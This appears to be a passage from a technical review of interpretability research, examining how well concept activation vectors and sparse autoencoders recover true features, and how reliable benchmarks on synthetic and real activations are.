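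Having no position-specific weights improved the filter-CAV's ordinary accuracy, hard accuracy and segmentation score. Ordinary "building" probes often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky. Position-free probes did this much less. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found a similar dependence on position, as CAVs trained on stripes on the left and CAVs trained on stripes on the right responded differently to the two sides.

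### Do the measures favour filter-CAVs?

The filter-CAV beat the pattern-CAV in every column of the table, with and without position-specific weights. More data would probably widen the gap, because filter-CAVs became more accurate as the number of positive images per concept rose to 250, while pattern-CAVs did well with few images and then stopped improving. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that if 99 of 100 horse images contain grass, the one without grass hardly changes an average, but a classifier can move its boundary to fit that image. The same thing happened with the rulers and large moles in Case B.

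However, a correct direction can have a low robustness score. Suppose the only change in Case A is more glare, which shifts the activation along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The pattern-CAV points exactly along the true direction, (1, 0), and has a robustness of 0.29. The filter-CAV is tilted away from the glare and has a robustness of 0.91. A CAV scores higher when it ignores distractors, which helps with detection but can make its direction less accurate. Hard accuracy also measures detection. The table is therefore good evidence for filter-CAVs as detectors of ordinary objects, but weaker evidence that their directions are closer to the true ones.

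High robustness alone is also weak evidence that a probe is good. At the usual image size, this layer's activation has about 100,000 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large are almost at right angles, so a randomly chosen CAV would have a robustness of about 0.997, higher than almost every trained probe in the study. The segmentation score has no fixed baseline, because a probe whose evidence is spread evenly over the image gets a score equal to the share of the image that the object covers.

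Another test used ResNet50's own classes, which include 117 dog breeds. A direction for "dog" should raise the scores of these classes more than others, so researchers roughly know the right answer without inserting anything. For every kind of CAV, a small step towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. So the CAVs capture something of the concept, despite their poor hard accuracy. But at several other late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out from other classes, and the test covered only one concept.

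### Changing the concept dataset

If a probe learns the surroundings in its training photographs, a different set of photographs should give a different CAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already found this in their earlier study of concept datasets, where they explained the same scene classifier once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For 32 concepts that the probes detected well in both datasets, each concept's two CAVs had a mean cosine of only about 0.08. The probes for "rock", for example, had AUROCs of 0.93 in ADE20k and 0.83 in Pascal, but the cosine between their CAVs was −0.02.

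Other kinds of explanation also changed with the collection. Of 123 single neurons labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The explanation for the class "hockey arena" changed from grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard to plaything and road.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's 10,103 images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's 19,733. About 92% of the dog images in the two collections therefore come from Pascal, compared with 31% of the images without dogs. On a balanced random sample, a probe that only recognised which collection an image came from would classify "dog" with about 81% accuracy. This figure is calculated rather than measured, but it suggests that anyone who trains probes on Broden could check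 for this problem by taking the positive and negative images from the same collection.

CAVs from two collections can have a low cosine even if the concept has the same direction in both. Suppose a second set of ruler photographs has glare that raises one neuron while it lowers the other. The true direction is still (1, 0), but the filter-CAV becomes (0.6, 0.5) instead of (0.6, −0.5). Their cosine is 0.18, although each has an AUROC of 0.95 on its own photographs. Pattern-CAVs would match in this example, but they would differ if dogs appeared with sofas in one collection and with sheep in the other. Computing both kinds of CAV on both collections would help distinguish these explanations.

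More images from one collection won't remove the disagreement. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau found that a CAV's variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. But even a pattern-CAV computed from unlimited images would include the surroundings that accompany the concept in that collection. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that a TCAV score can stay unstable after the CAV has stabilized. If a concept doesn't influence a class, the sensitivity stays near zero and its sign is random, however many examples the researcher adds. They replace the sign with a smooth function, which makes the score steadier but doesn't change the CAV's direction.

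The same problem limits a check for single neurons in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The check draws many random samples from a concept dataset, uses each one to label the neuron, and reports how often each label appears. This shows whether a label depends on a few images. But every sample comes from the same dataset, so a neuron could be labeled "horse" in every sample from Pascal and still be labeled "pool table" in ADE20k.

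Concept vectors from two collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert, agree better than those from ADE20k and Pascal. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) compares averaged vectors from the two collections and reports a cosine of 0.41, well above the level for random vectors. The paper takes this as evidence that concept vectors generalise across datasets. The closer agreement could be because chest X-rays resemble one another far more than scene photographs do. But a cosine of 0.41 still puts the vectors about 66 degrees apart. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain that gap, because averaged vectors within one collection had similarities of about 0.97.

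### When the test shares the probe's flaw

Researchers can also check concept methods on natural data by using networks trained for a known purpose. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained control networks to detect one skin feature each, so they knew which concept TCAV should identify. Their first control for "blue-whitish veil" compared images from the top and bottom quarters of a model's predicted scores for that feature. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, and the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood-vessel patterns.

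TCAV nevertheless picked out "veil" in six of eight settings. Rahman and colleagues call this result circular because the images that defined the CAV came from the same scores and shared the same accidental differences. A method that instead changes concepts in generated images showed that the network responded much more to blood vessels and pigmentation.

For a fairer test, they paired images that differed strongly in one feature but had similar scores for the other six. TCAV then found the right concept in 11 of 16 networks, failing on all four vision transformers and one ResNet-50. Surroundings may therefore not be the main cause of these failures. The same pairing could improve the training images for a CAV, such as by matching every horse photograph with a horseless photograph of a similar field. But this requires good labels for the other concepts. When a second model scored the paired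 skin images, some of the other features still differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations.

### Probe, labels or network?

When a "boat" probe does badly on boats without water, it may have had too few examples to separate boats from water, or annotators may have overlooked boats in some of the images they marked as having none. The network may also represent boats and water along similar directions, as it may with beards and moustaches. In that case, a CAV that includes water would describe the network accurately.

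The results on ResNet50 suggest that the probe is at least partly responsible. With only 100 training images and about 100,000 numbers per activation, logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. Many different boundaries can do this, and the training algorithm partly determines which one is chosen. Filter-CAVs improved with more images, and segmentation-CAVs had better hard accuracy at the same layer, so the activations contained information that the filter-CAVs missed.

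It is unclear how far these results extend to other probes and networks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used one network, measured alignment at one layer, and did not penalise large weights. Penalising them moves a filter-CAV towards the pattern-CAV, which did worse on their measures, but it can also reduce the influence of chance differences between a few images. All their concepts were objects with outlines, so the measures don't directly apply to a concept such as "slight colour shift between scanners".

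No CAV had a hard accuracy above 61%, and the study can't show what accounts for the rest of the shortfall. A useful experiment would be to train the probes on objects with randomly changed backgrounds and test them on new ones. A large improvement would mean that the layer represents the objects separately from their surroundings and that the original training photographs caused the problem. If accuracy stayed near 60%, the limit could be the layer, the small size of some objects or the pasted images.

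Even a large improvement wouldn't reveal the ground-truth direction, which researchers can compute only by adding the horse to a photograph or erasing it.

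## Do simulated activations rank sparse autoencoders correctly?

Experiments on simulated activations have shown that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the features they consist of. Simulated activations are less useful for choosing between SAEs, because one architecture ranked first in one group's runs on a synthetic benchmark and last in another group's. Tests on real language models are often too noisy to show which ranking is right, unless the SAEs differ a lot. However, supervised probes detect concepts better than SAE latents do on both simulated and real activations.

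### The usual recipe

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the right answer. Instead, they choose a set of features themselves and add them up to make activations:

$$a = \sum_i c_i f_i + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The strength $c_i$ is zero for most features in any one activation. Features usually far outnumber neurons, so their directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

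An SAE rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat a = \sum_j z_j w_j + b'$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $z_j$ is how active it is. The two formulas have the same form, so the simulation guarantees that the SAE's main assumption is true. In a real network, a concept might correspond to a curved region, and then there would be no single $f_i$ to find.

Even when the assumption holds, an SAE may fail. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that uses the same weights to read and rebuild activations. In one example, three features share two neurons. The first feature has a neuron to itself, while the second and third push the other neuron in opposite directions. If the three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE reads the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature looks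 weaker than the first, and the third disappears. Cui and colleagues prove that such an SAE recovers all the features if they are so rare that two almost never occur together, but that it can fail otherwise.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated activations with 100 neurons and 3,200 features in random directions. On average, 20 features were active at once. In the constant setting, every feature had the same 1 in 160 chance of being active. In the more realistic setting, the chances ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, because some features of language models are far more common than others.

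They tested four SAE architectures, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number for every input. BatchTopK keeps that number on average over a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka also trains smaller groups of its latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the first latents to represent common, general features. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the simulation's numbers, which are unknown for a real network.

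Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{E\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{E\lVert a - E[a]\rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. The recovery score for each true feature is its highest cosine similarity with any latent.

In the constant setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, and the other three architectures recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. In the realistic setting, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Across the two settings, the other three architectures still had an explained variance between 0.67 and 0.73.

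A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for 12% of its squared length. If each further direction accounts for 12% of what remains, 20 directions leave $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%, unexplained. A careful search could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance using directions unrelated to the true features. An SAE selects its latents in a single step, so it will do worse, but an explained variance of 0.7 is still weak evidence that it has found the true features.

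Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The true number of active features varies between activations with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK can't be succeeding because a fixed limit of 20 matches the data better. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the strict limit from other differences in training.

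In the realistic setting, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so an SAE gains very little by learning the rest. But an engineer looking for a rare artifact may need those features.

The simulation is unusually crowded, which weakens Korznikov and colleagues' argument that real networks would be harder still because their features are also correlated. Even if an SAE had all the true directions and scored each feature by its dot product with the activation, only about 7 of the 20 highest-scoring features would be active. An active feature would score about 1, plus or minus about 0.45 because of overlap with the other active features. The 3,180 inactive features would score around 0 with similar random errors, so many of them would also score above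 1.

The size of this error is roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ active features and $n$ neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 to 320 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers at each layer. If a similar number of true features are active, the error would be between 0.19 and 0.37. A real network could therefore be easier than the simulation in this respect, even if correlation makes it harder.

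### Partly random SAEs on a real language model

For a real model, Korznikov and colleagues couldn't measure recovery. They asked instead whether the usual tests could distinguish a trained SAE from one that wasn't free to learn. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They made three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training.
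- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and compared them on four tests. One test measured explained variance. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second model use the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of the 100 texts do. For probing, they trained a classifier on the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment.

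The fourth test edits facts. It replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to change the model's answer for the city's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The table shows results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents.

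| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The scores are close, but no single baseline matches them on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but each is much worse on the other task. In their significance tests, which covered three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

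The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly, but a cosine of 0.6 with the feature may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a new direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68. This stricter version is better evidence for their conclusion.

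A simpler explanation for the frozen decoder's good probing score is that probing uses only how active each latent is, and this SAE's encoder was free to learn. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) confirmed that the decoder doesn't matter here by shuffling the decoder of a published SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The SAE's probing and interpretability scores stayed the same, while its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE can therefore pass two of the standard tests with the wrong directions, which would be a serious problem for anyone using those directions to steer a model.

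Chanin also replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep about the same number of latents active. Probing accuracy with five latents fell from 0.86 to 0.74, interpretability from 0.79 to 0.69, and editing from 0.70 to 0.29. The tests therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one. But a reader who expects a useless SAE to score 0.5 could mistake an accuracy of 0.74 for a good result, so Korznikov and colleagues are right to recommend reporting random baselines, even if their baselines don't quite match trained SAEs.

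A baseline is also useful when the trained SAE does badly. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs had editing scores of about 0.51, and the restricted ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact. The near tie probably means that editing worked for none of the SAEs, not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

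Researchers can randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether the underlying model is trained or random. A random model has learned no concepts, so a high interpretability score can't by itself show that an SAE has found features the model learned.

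Finally, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether TopK's success in the simulation carried over to Gemma-2-2B. The restricted versions of TopK again came close to the trained one, and the researchers conclude that TopK's better recovery was an artifact of the simplified simulation. Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because if the tests can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

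### A larger simulation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents a simulation meant to be closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal. The simulation also includes weaker random correlations between features, and a few features are much more common than the rest.

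The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They score each SAE against the known features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine is as high as possible, and averages the cosines:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot f_i|$$

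where the sum runs over the pairs and every direction has length 1. An SAE with random directions would score about 0.15.

The F1 score measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature. If a latent is active on 100 activations, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature occurs 160 times in all, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.62. An SAE with good directions can still have a poor F1 score if its latents are active too often.

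Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 in this simulation, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes on the same activations, using labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these reached an average F1 of 0.97. So the activations contained enough information to detect the features, and the SAEs failed to extract some of it. The probes had the advantage of labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, but SAEs are supposed to be good at learning without labels.

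The most informative result came from Matching Pursuit, an architecture that picks the latent closest to the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. This is the careful search from the rough calculation above. It had the best reconstruction of all the architectures but a poor MCC and F1, so a researcher who compared SAEs only by reconstruction would have wrongly chosen it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, explained variance fell for the other architectures but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 got worse.

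Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, meaning that an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is weakened by the fact that the simulation may be harder than a real network in at least one way. Its features have nearly random directions, whereas a real network may learn to place features that often occur together at right angles, so that they interfere less. An SAE could then do better on the real network than in the simulation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't model such geometry, and that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should be correlated. Failing the benchmark is therefore a good reason to suspect an architecture but not to reject it outright, and passing doesn't show that the architecture will work on a language model.

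As evidence that its results carry over to language models, "Evaluating Concept Representations on Synthetic and Real-World Data" lists several that match earlier findings on those models, including that Matryoshka autoencoders have good test scores but poor reconstruction. These matches are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a prediction that later came true, because the findings were already known.

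### The same benchmark with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*, using the settings from their own simulation. They measured recovery by the mean highest cosine similarity between true and learned features, which doesn't require each latent to match a different true feature.

| Architecture | Explained variance, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
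|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. They hadn't tested TopK, so TopK's first place here doesn't contradict their results, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU also beat Matryoshka in this table. The different recovery score may be part of the reason. Training is another likely cause. Matryoshka is prone to latents that are almost never active, especially when few can be active at once, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had developed an extra training term to reduce this. A ranking on simulated activations therefore depends on how well each architecture was trained, even when the true features are identical.

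The table also qualifies the claim that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery. With 20 active latents, explained variance and recovery rank the four architectures in the same order. With 100, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK change places, and their scores are almost equal. A high explained variance doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features, but in this experiment the SAE with the higher explained variance had usually found more of them. This pattern can fail when architectures choose their latents in very different ways, as Matching Pursuit shows.

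### Can tests on real models settle the ranking?

Researchers would need a trustworthy ranking on real models to find out which simulated ranking is right. Most use SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin audited six of its tests, including versions of the interpretability, probing and editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used.

Two other tests remove latents. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained to recognise doctors from texts in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions. Both tests have a setting for the number of latents to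 remove.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, to find the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run on each could reliably detect. He then followed four SAEs through training. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, which he had co-developed, and used rank correlation to compare their order on simulated versions of the tests with their order on MCC (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse).

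| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | rises | – |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | rises | 0.70 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | rises | could not test |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | rises | could not test |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
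| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | falls | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | falls | 0.60 |

For TPP with 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so a single run is nearly useless for comparing SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, and treats a score that falls during training as a clear warning sign about the metric. A falling score is weaker evidence against the metric than it seems, because the latents might really be getting worse. Training improves an SAE's reconstruction, but in the simulations an SAE can reconstruct activations well without having good features.

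The simulated version of SCR gives a more convincing reason to distrust the metric. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, which is possible only with simulated activations, and SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

However, it covers only some of the tests. The interpretability test needs texts that a person or a language model can describe, and editing needs a model that states facts, so neither has a simulated version. Even for probing, Chanin had to decide how human concepts relate to a network's features. He suggests that "the letter L" might correspond to one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase, so he defined some simulated concepts as combinations of two or three features. Nobody knows how common such combinations are in a real model.

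The simulated version of a test can also be too easy. With 16 latents, probing accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The best and worst SAEs therefore scored almost the same on this test.

Results may also depend on details of the simulation. Chanin repeated the comparison with features that were active more often, less often, or with more variable strength. For SCR with 10 latents, the rank correlation with MCC was 0.90 in one variant and −0.10 in another. He takes this as a sign that SCR is unreliable, but he trained five SAEs for each variant, and a rank correlation over only five SAEs can vary a lot by chance.

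Using simulated activations to judge tests on real models is also somewhat circular. *SynthSAEBench* is credible partly because its results agree with those on SAEBench, and the audit then uses it to decide which SAEBench scores to trust. The repeated runs on real SAEs avoid this problem because they need no ground truth, but a test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing.

Small differences between SAEs are the hardest to measure. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the variants from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. In the usual probing test with one latent, a different variant scored highest with each seed. The tests agreed much better on four SAEs with larger design differences, with an average rank correlation of 0.44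 rather than 0.08. Researchers can therefore check whether a simulation is right about large differences between architectures, but they have no reliable way to check its ranking of small improvements.

### Probing and steering real models

Most engineers care more about whether any SAE is better than a simpler method than about which SAE is best. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets, each with a yes/no question about a text. They compared probes that use a few SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse even where one might expect them to help, such as with few labelled examples, some wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

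SAEs outperformed ordinary methods on some individual datasets, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried combining the two, but no such combination consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. SAEs first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which is close to an engineer's search for rulers, but simple methods gave similar results.

The probes' lead on *SynthSAEBench* agrees with this result. The true features there are directions by construction, so SAEs can lose to probes even if the SAEs' basic assumption about networks is correct. This is probably the most useful thing simulated activations add to the debate, because on a real model one could always blame the loss on a false assumption.

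The best-known comparison of steering methods is *AxBench*, which tested two sizes of Gemma-2. Prompting, or telling the model in words what to do, steered better than every other method, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

The machine-written responses in *AxBench* could favour supervised methods. The model that generates them may express a concept in a few typical ways, such as by naming it outright. A method trained on these responses can learn those patterns, which also helps it in testing if the test responses come from the same model. An SAE trained on ordinary text doesn't have this advantage. But prompting needs no training examples, so this can't explain why prompting came first.

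Steering may also fail because a latent is labelled with the wrong concept, even if another latent in the same SAE represents that concept well. *Steering LLMs?* supports this explanation. It used a different method to label latents, and its SAEs performed on par with the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. This is still worse than prompting.

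The way researchers apply a latent also affects how well it steers a model. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) found that adding a latent at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word. Xie therefore used only the most relevant latent and reduced its strength as the text went on. With these changes, SAE steering outperformed the difference between mean activations, the language-model counterpart of the pattern-CAV, on mathematical reasoning and matched it on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a self-published experiment, also got better results from a carefully tuned latent than *AxBench* would suggest, but prompting still worked better.

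These replies make it likely that *AxBench* underestimates what SAEs can do when someone chooses and tunes the latents well. They don't address the random-baseline tests, since a latent can steer a model successfully without being one of the model's true features. They also don't show how much the machine-written responses contributed to the original ranking. Researchers could test this by keeping the concepts and methods from *AxBench* and replacing the generated responses with ones written by people.

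## Can more realistic synthetic data predict results on real data?

More realistic synthetic data has predicted some of the ways concept methods fail on real data, but there is little evidence that it predicts which method does best. Researchers have tried to make synthetic data more like real data by rendering images in which concepts occur together, building tasks that resemble practical uses of concept bottleneck models, and generating concept images from text. The predictions are most convincing when they are based on a known cause of failure, such as a missing concept, that researchers can also look for in real data.

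### Shapes that occur together

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues introduced Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images that each contain four shapes. The shapes differ in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. Each class is a combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to several classes. Since every combination has its own class, a network needs to represent colour, shape and texture to classify the images accurately. Drawing an image takes 0.004 seconds, so researchers can generate a new version of the dataset for each question they study.

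Researchers can control how often two concepts occur together in Elements. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, although triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

They call a CAV entangled with a second concept if it also gives higher scores to images that contain that concept. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, their cosine similarity was almost as high as between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

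Entanglement also affected TCAV scores. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the second version, "red" did too, although a striped triangle belongs to the class whatever its colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think that it probably doesn't use red and that the high score comes from the entangled CAV.

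Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise its score for the class because red is evidence of a triangle in this dataset. Another possible cause is the CAV's training images. The positive images for "red" contain only red shapes that occur in the dataset, so in the second version they should all be triangles. Researchers could use Elements to separate these explanations by recolouring a striped triangle from blue to red and measuring the class score, or by computing the "red" CAV from red squares, which the network has never seen.

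CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network represents such concepts in opposing directions. However, the way they chose negative images could produce the same result. Suppose a network represents $k$ equally common colours by vectors $h_1, \dots, h_k$ of length 1, all at right angles. The positive images for a colour contain only that colour, and the random negatives contain all of them, so the pattern-CAV for colour $i$ is $h_i - \bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average of the $k$ vectors. The cosine between two such CAVs is

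$$\frac{(h_i - \bar h)\cdot(h_j - \bar h)}{\lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert} = \frac{-1/k}{1 - 1/k} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The formula gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative cosines in a version with more colours and shapes. The formula is only a guide here, because they used linear classifiers instead of mean differences, but it shows that CAVs can oppose each other even when the representations don't.

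### What recurred on photographs and skin images

Nicolson and colleagues looked for the same problems in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. CAVs for related concepts were again similar. The CAV for "sidewalk" was closest to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road. The pattern was less clear than with Elements, and they doubt that real datasets will show the same groups of negative cosines, because real concepts are rarely split into a few mutually exclusive options.

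Disagreement between layers recurred more clearly. Two CAVs for the same concept are consistent across layers if adding the first at an early layer always has the same effect as adding the second at a later one. This usually can't happen, because many layers replace negative values with zero. Adding 0.5 to a neuron's value raises the output by 0.5 if the value is 2 but changes nothing if it is −1, and no single vector at the later layer can match both effects.

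To see how much this affects TCAV, Nicolson and colleagues recorded the share $p$ of layers in which a concept seemed to raise a class score, and computed

$$|2(p - 0.5)|$$

which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. The ImageNet test covered eight layers, for which coin flips would average about 0.27. But for 23% of the combinations of concept and class on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, the value was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The two networks differ in size and the ImageNet concepts were a small selection, so the similar averages may be partly a coincidence. Still, someone who had tested only Elements would have been right to check several layers of the larger network.

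The skin images are closer to the engineer's problem with rulers. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks", and for rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative images were random, and 60% to 75% accurate when the negatives were images labelled "absent" for the concept. The classifiers for rulers and the dark areas were 80% to 90% accurate.

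When the "absent" images were the negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive cosine similarity only with the CAV for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this, and conclude that these CAVs don't represent their concepts. But both concepts require visible blood vessels, so a CAV that contrasts either one with "absent" should partly represent the presence of vessels. To find a direction for "irregular", an engineer could instead use images with regular vessels as negatives.

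Nicolson and colleagues don't trust either set of medical CAVs enough to interpret their TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Irregular patterns raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect, and the result was the same in most layers. For rulers, the CAVs were accurate but the scores were contradictory. The scores suggested that rulers raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another, although the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. After these checks, the engineer still wouldn't know whether her classifier relies on rulers.

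Position mattered on all three kinds of image. Nicolson and colleagues measured how much of a CAV's length comes from each position in a layer's grid. CAVs for "dark borders" put most of their weight at the top of the image, so the team retrained them on randomly flipped images, and the CAVs' accuracy improved. The researchers also trained an Elements network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Its TCAV scores were high for stripes on the left and often insignificant for stripes on the right, so a position-free CAV would not have captured position information that the network uses. The effect was weaker in vision transformers.

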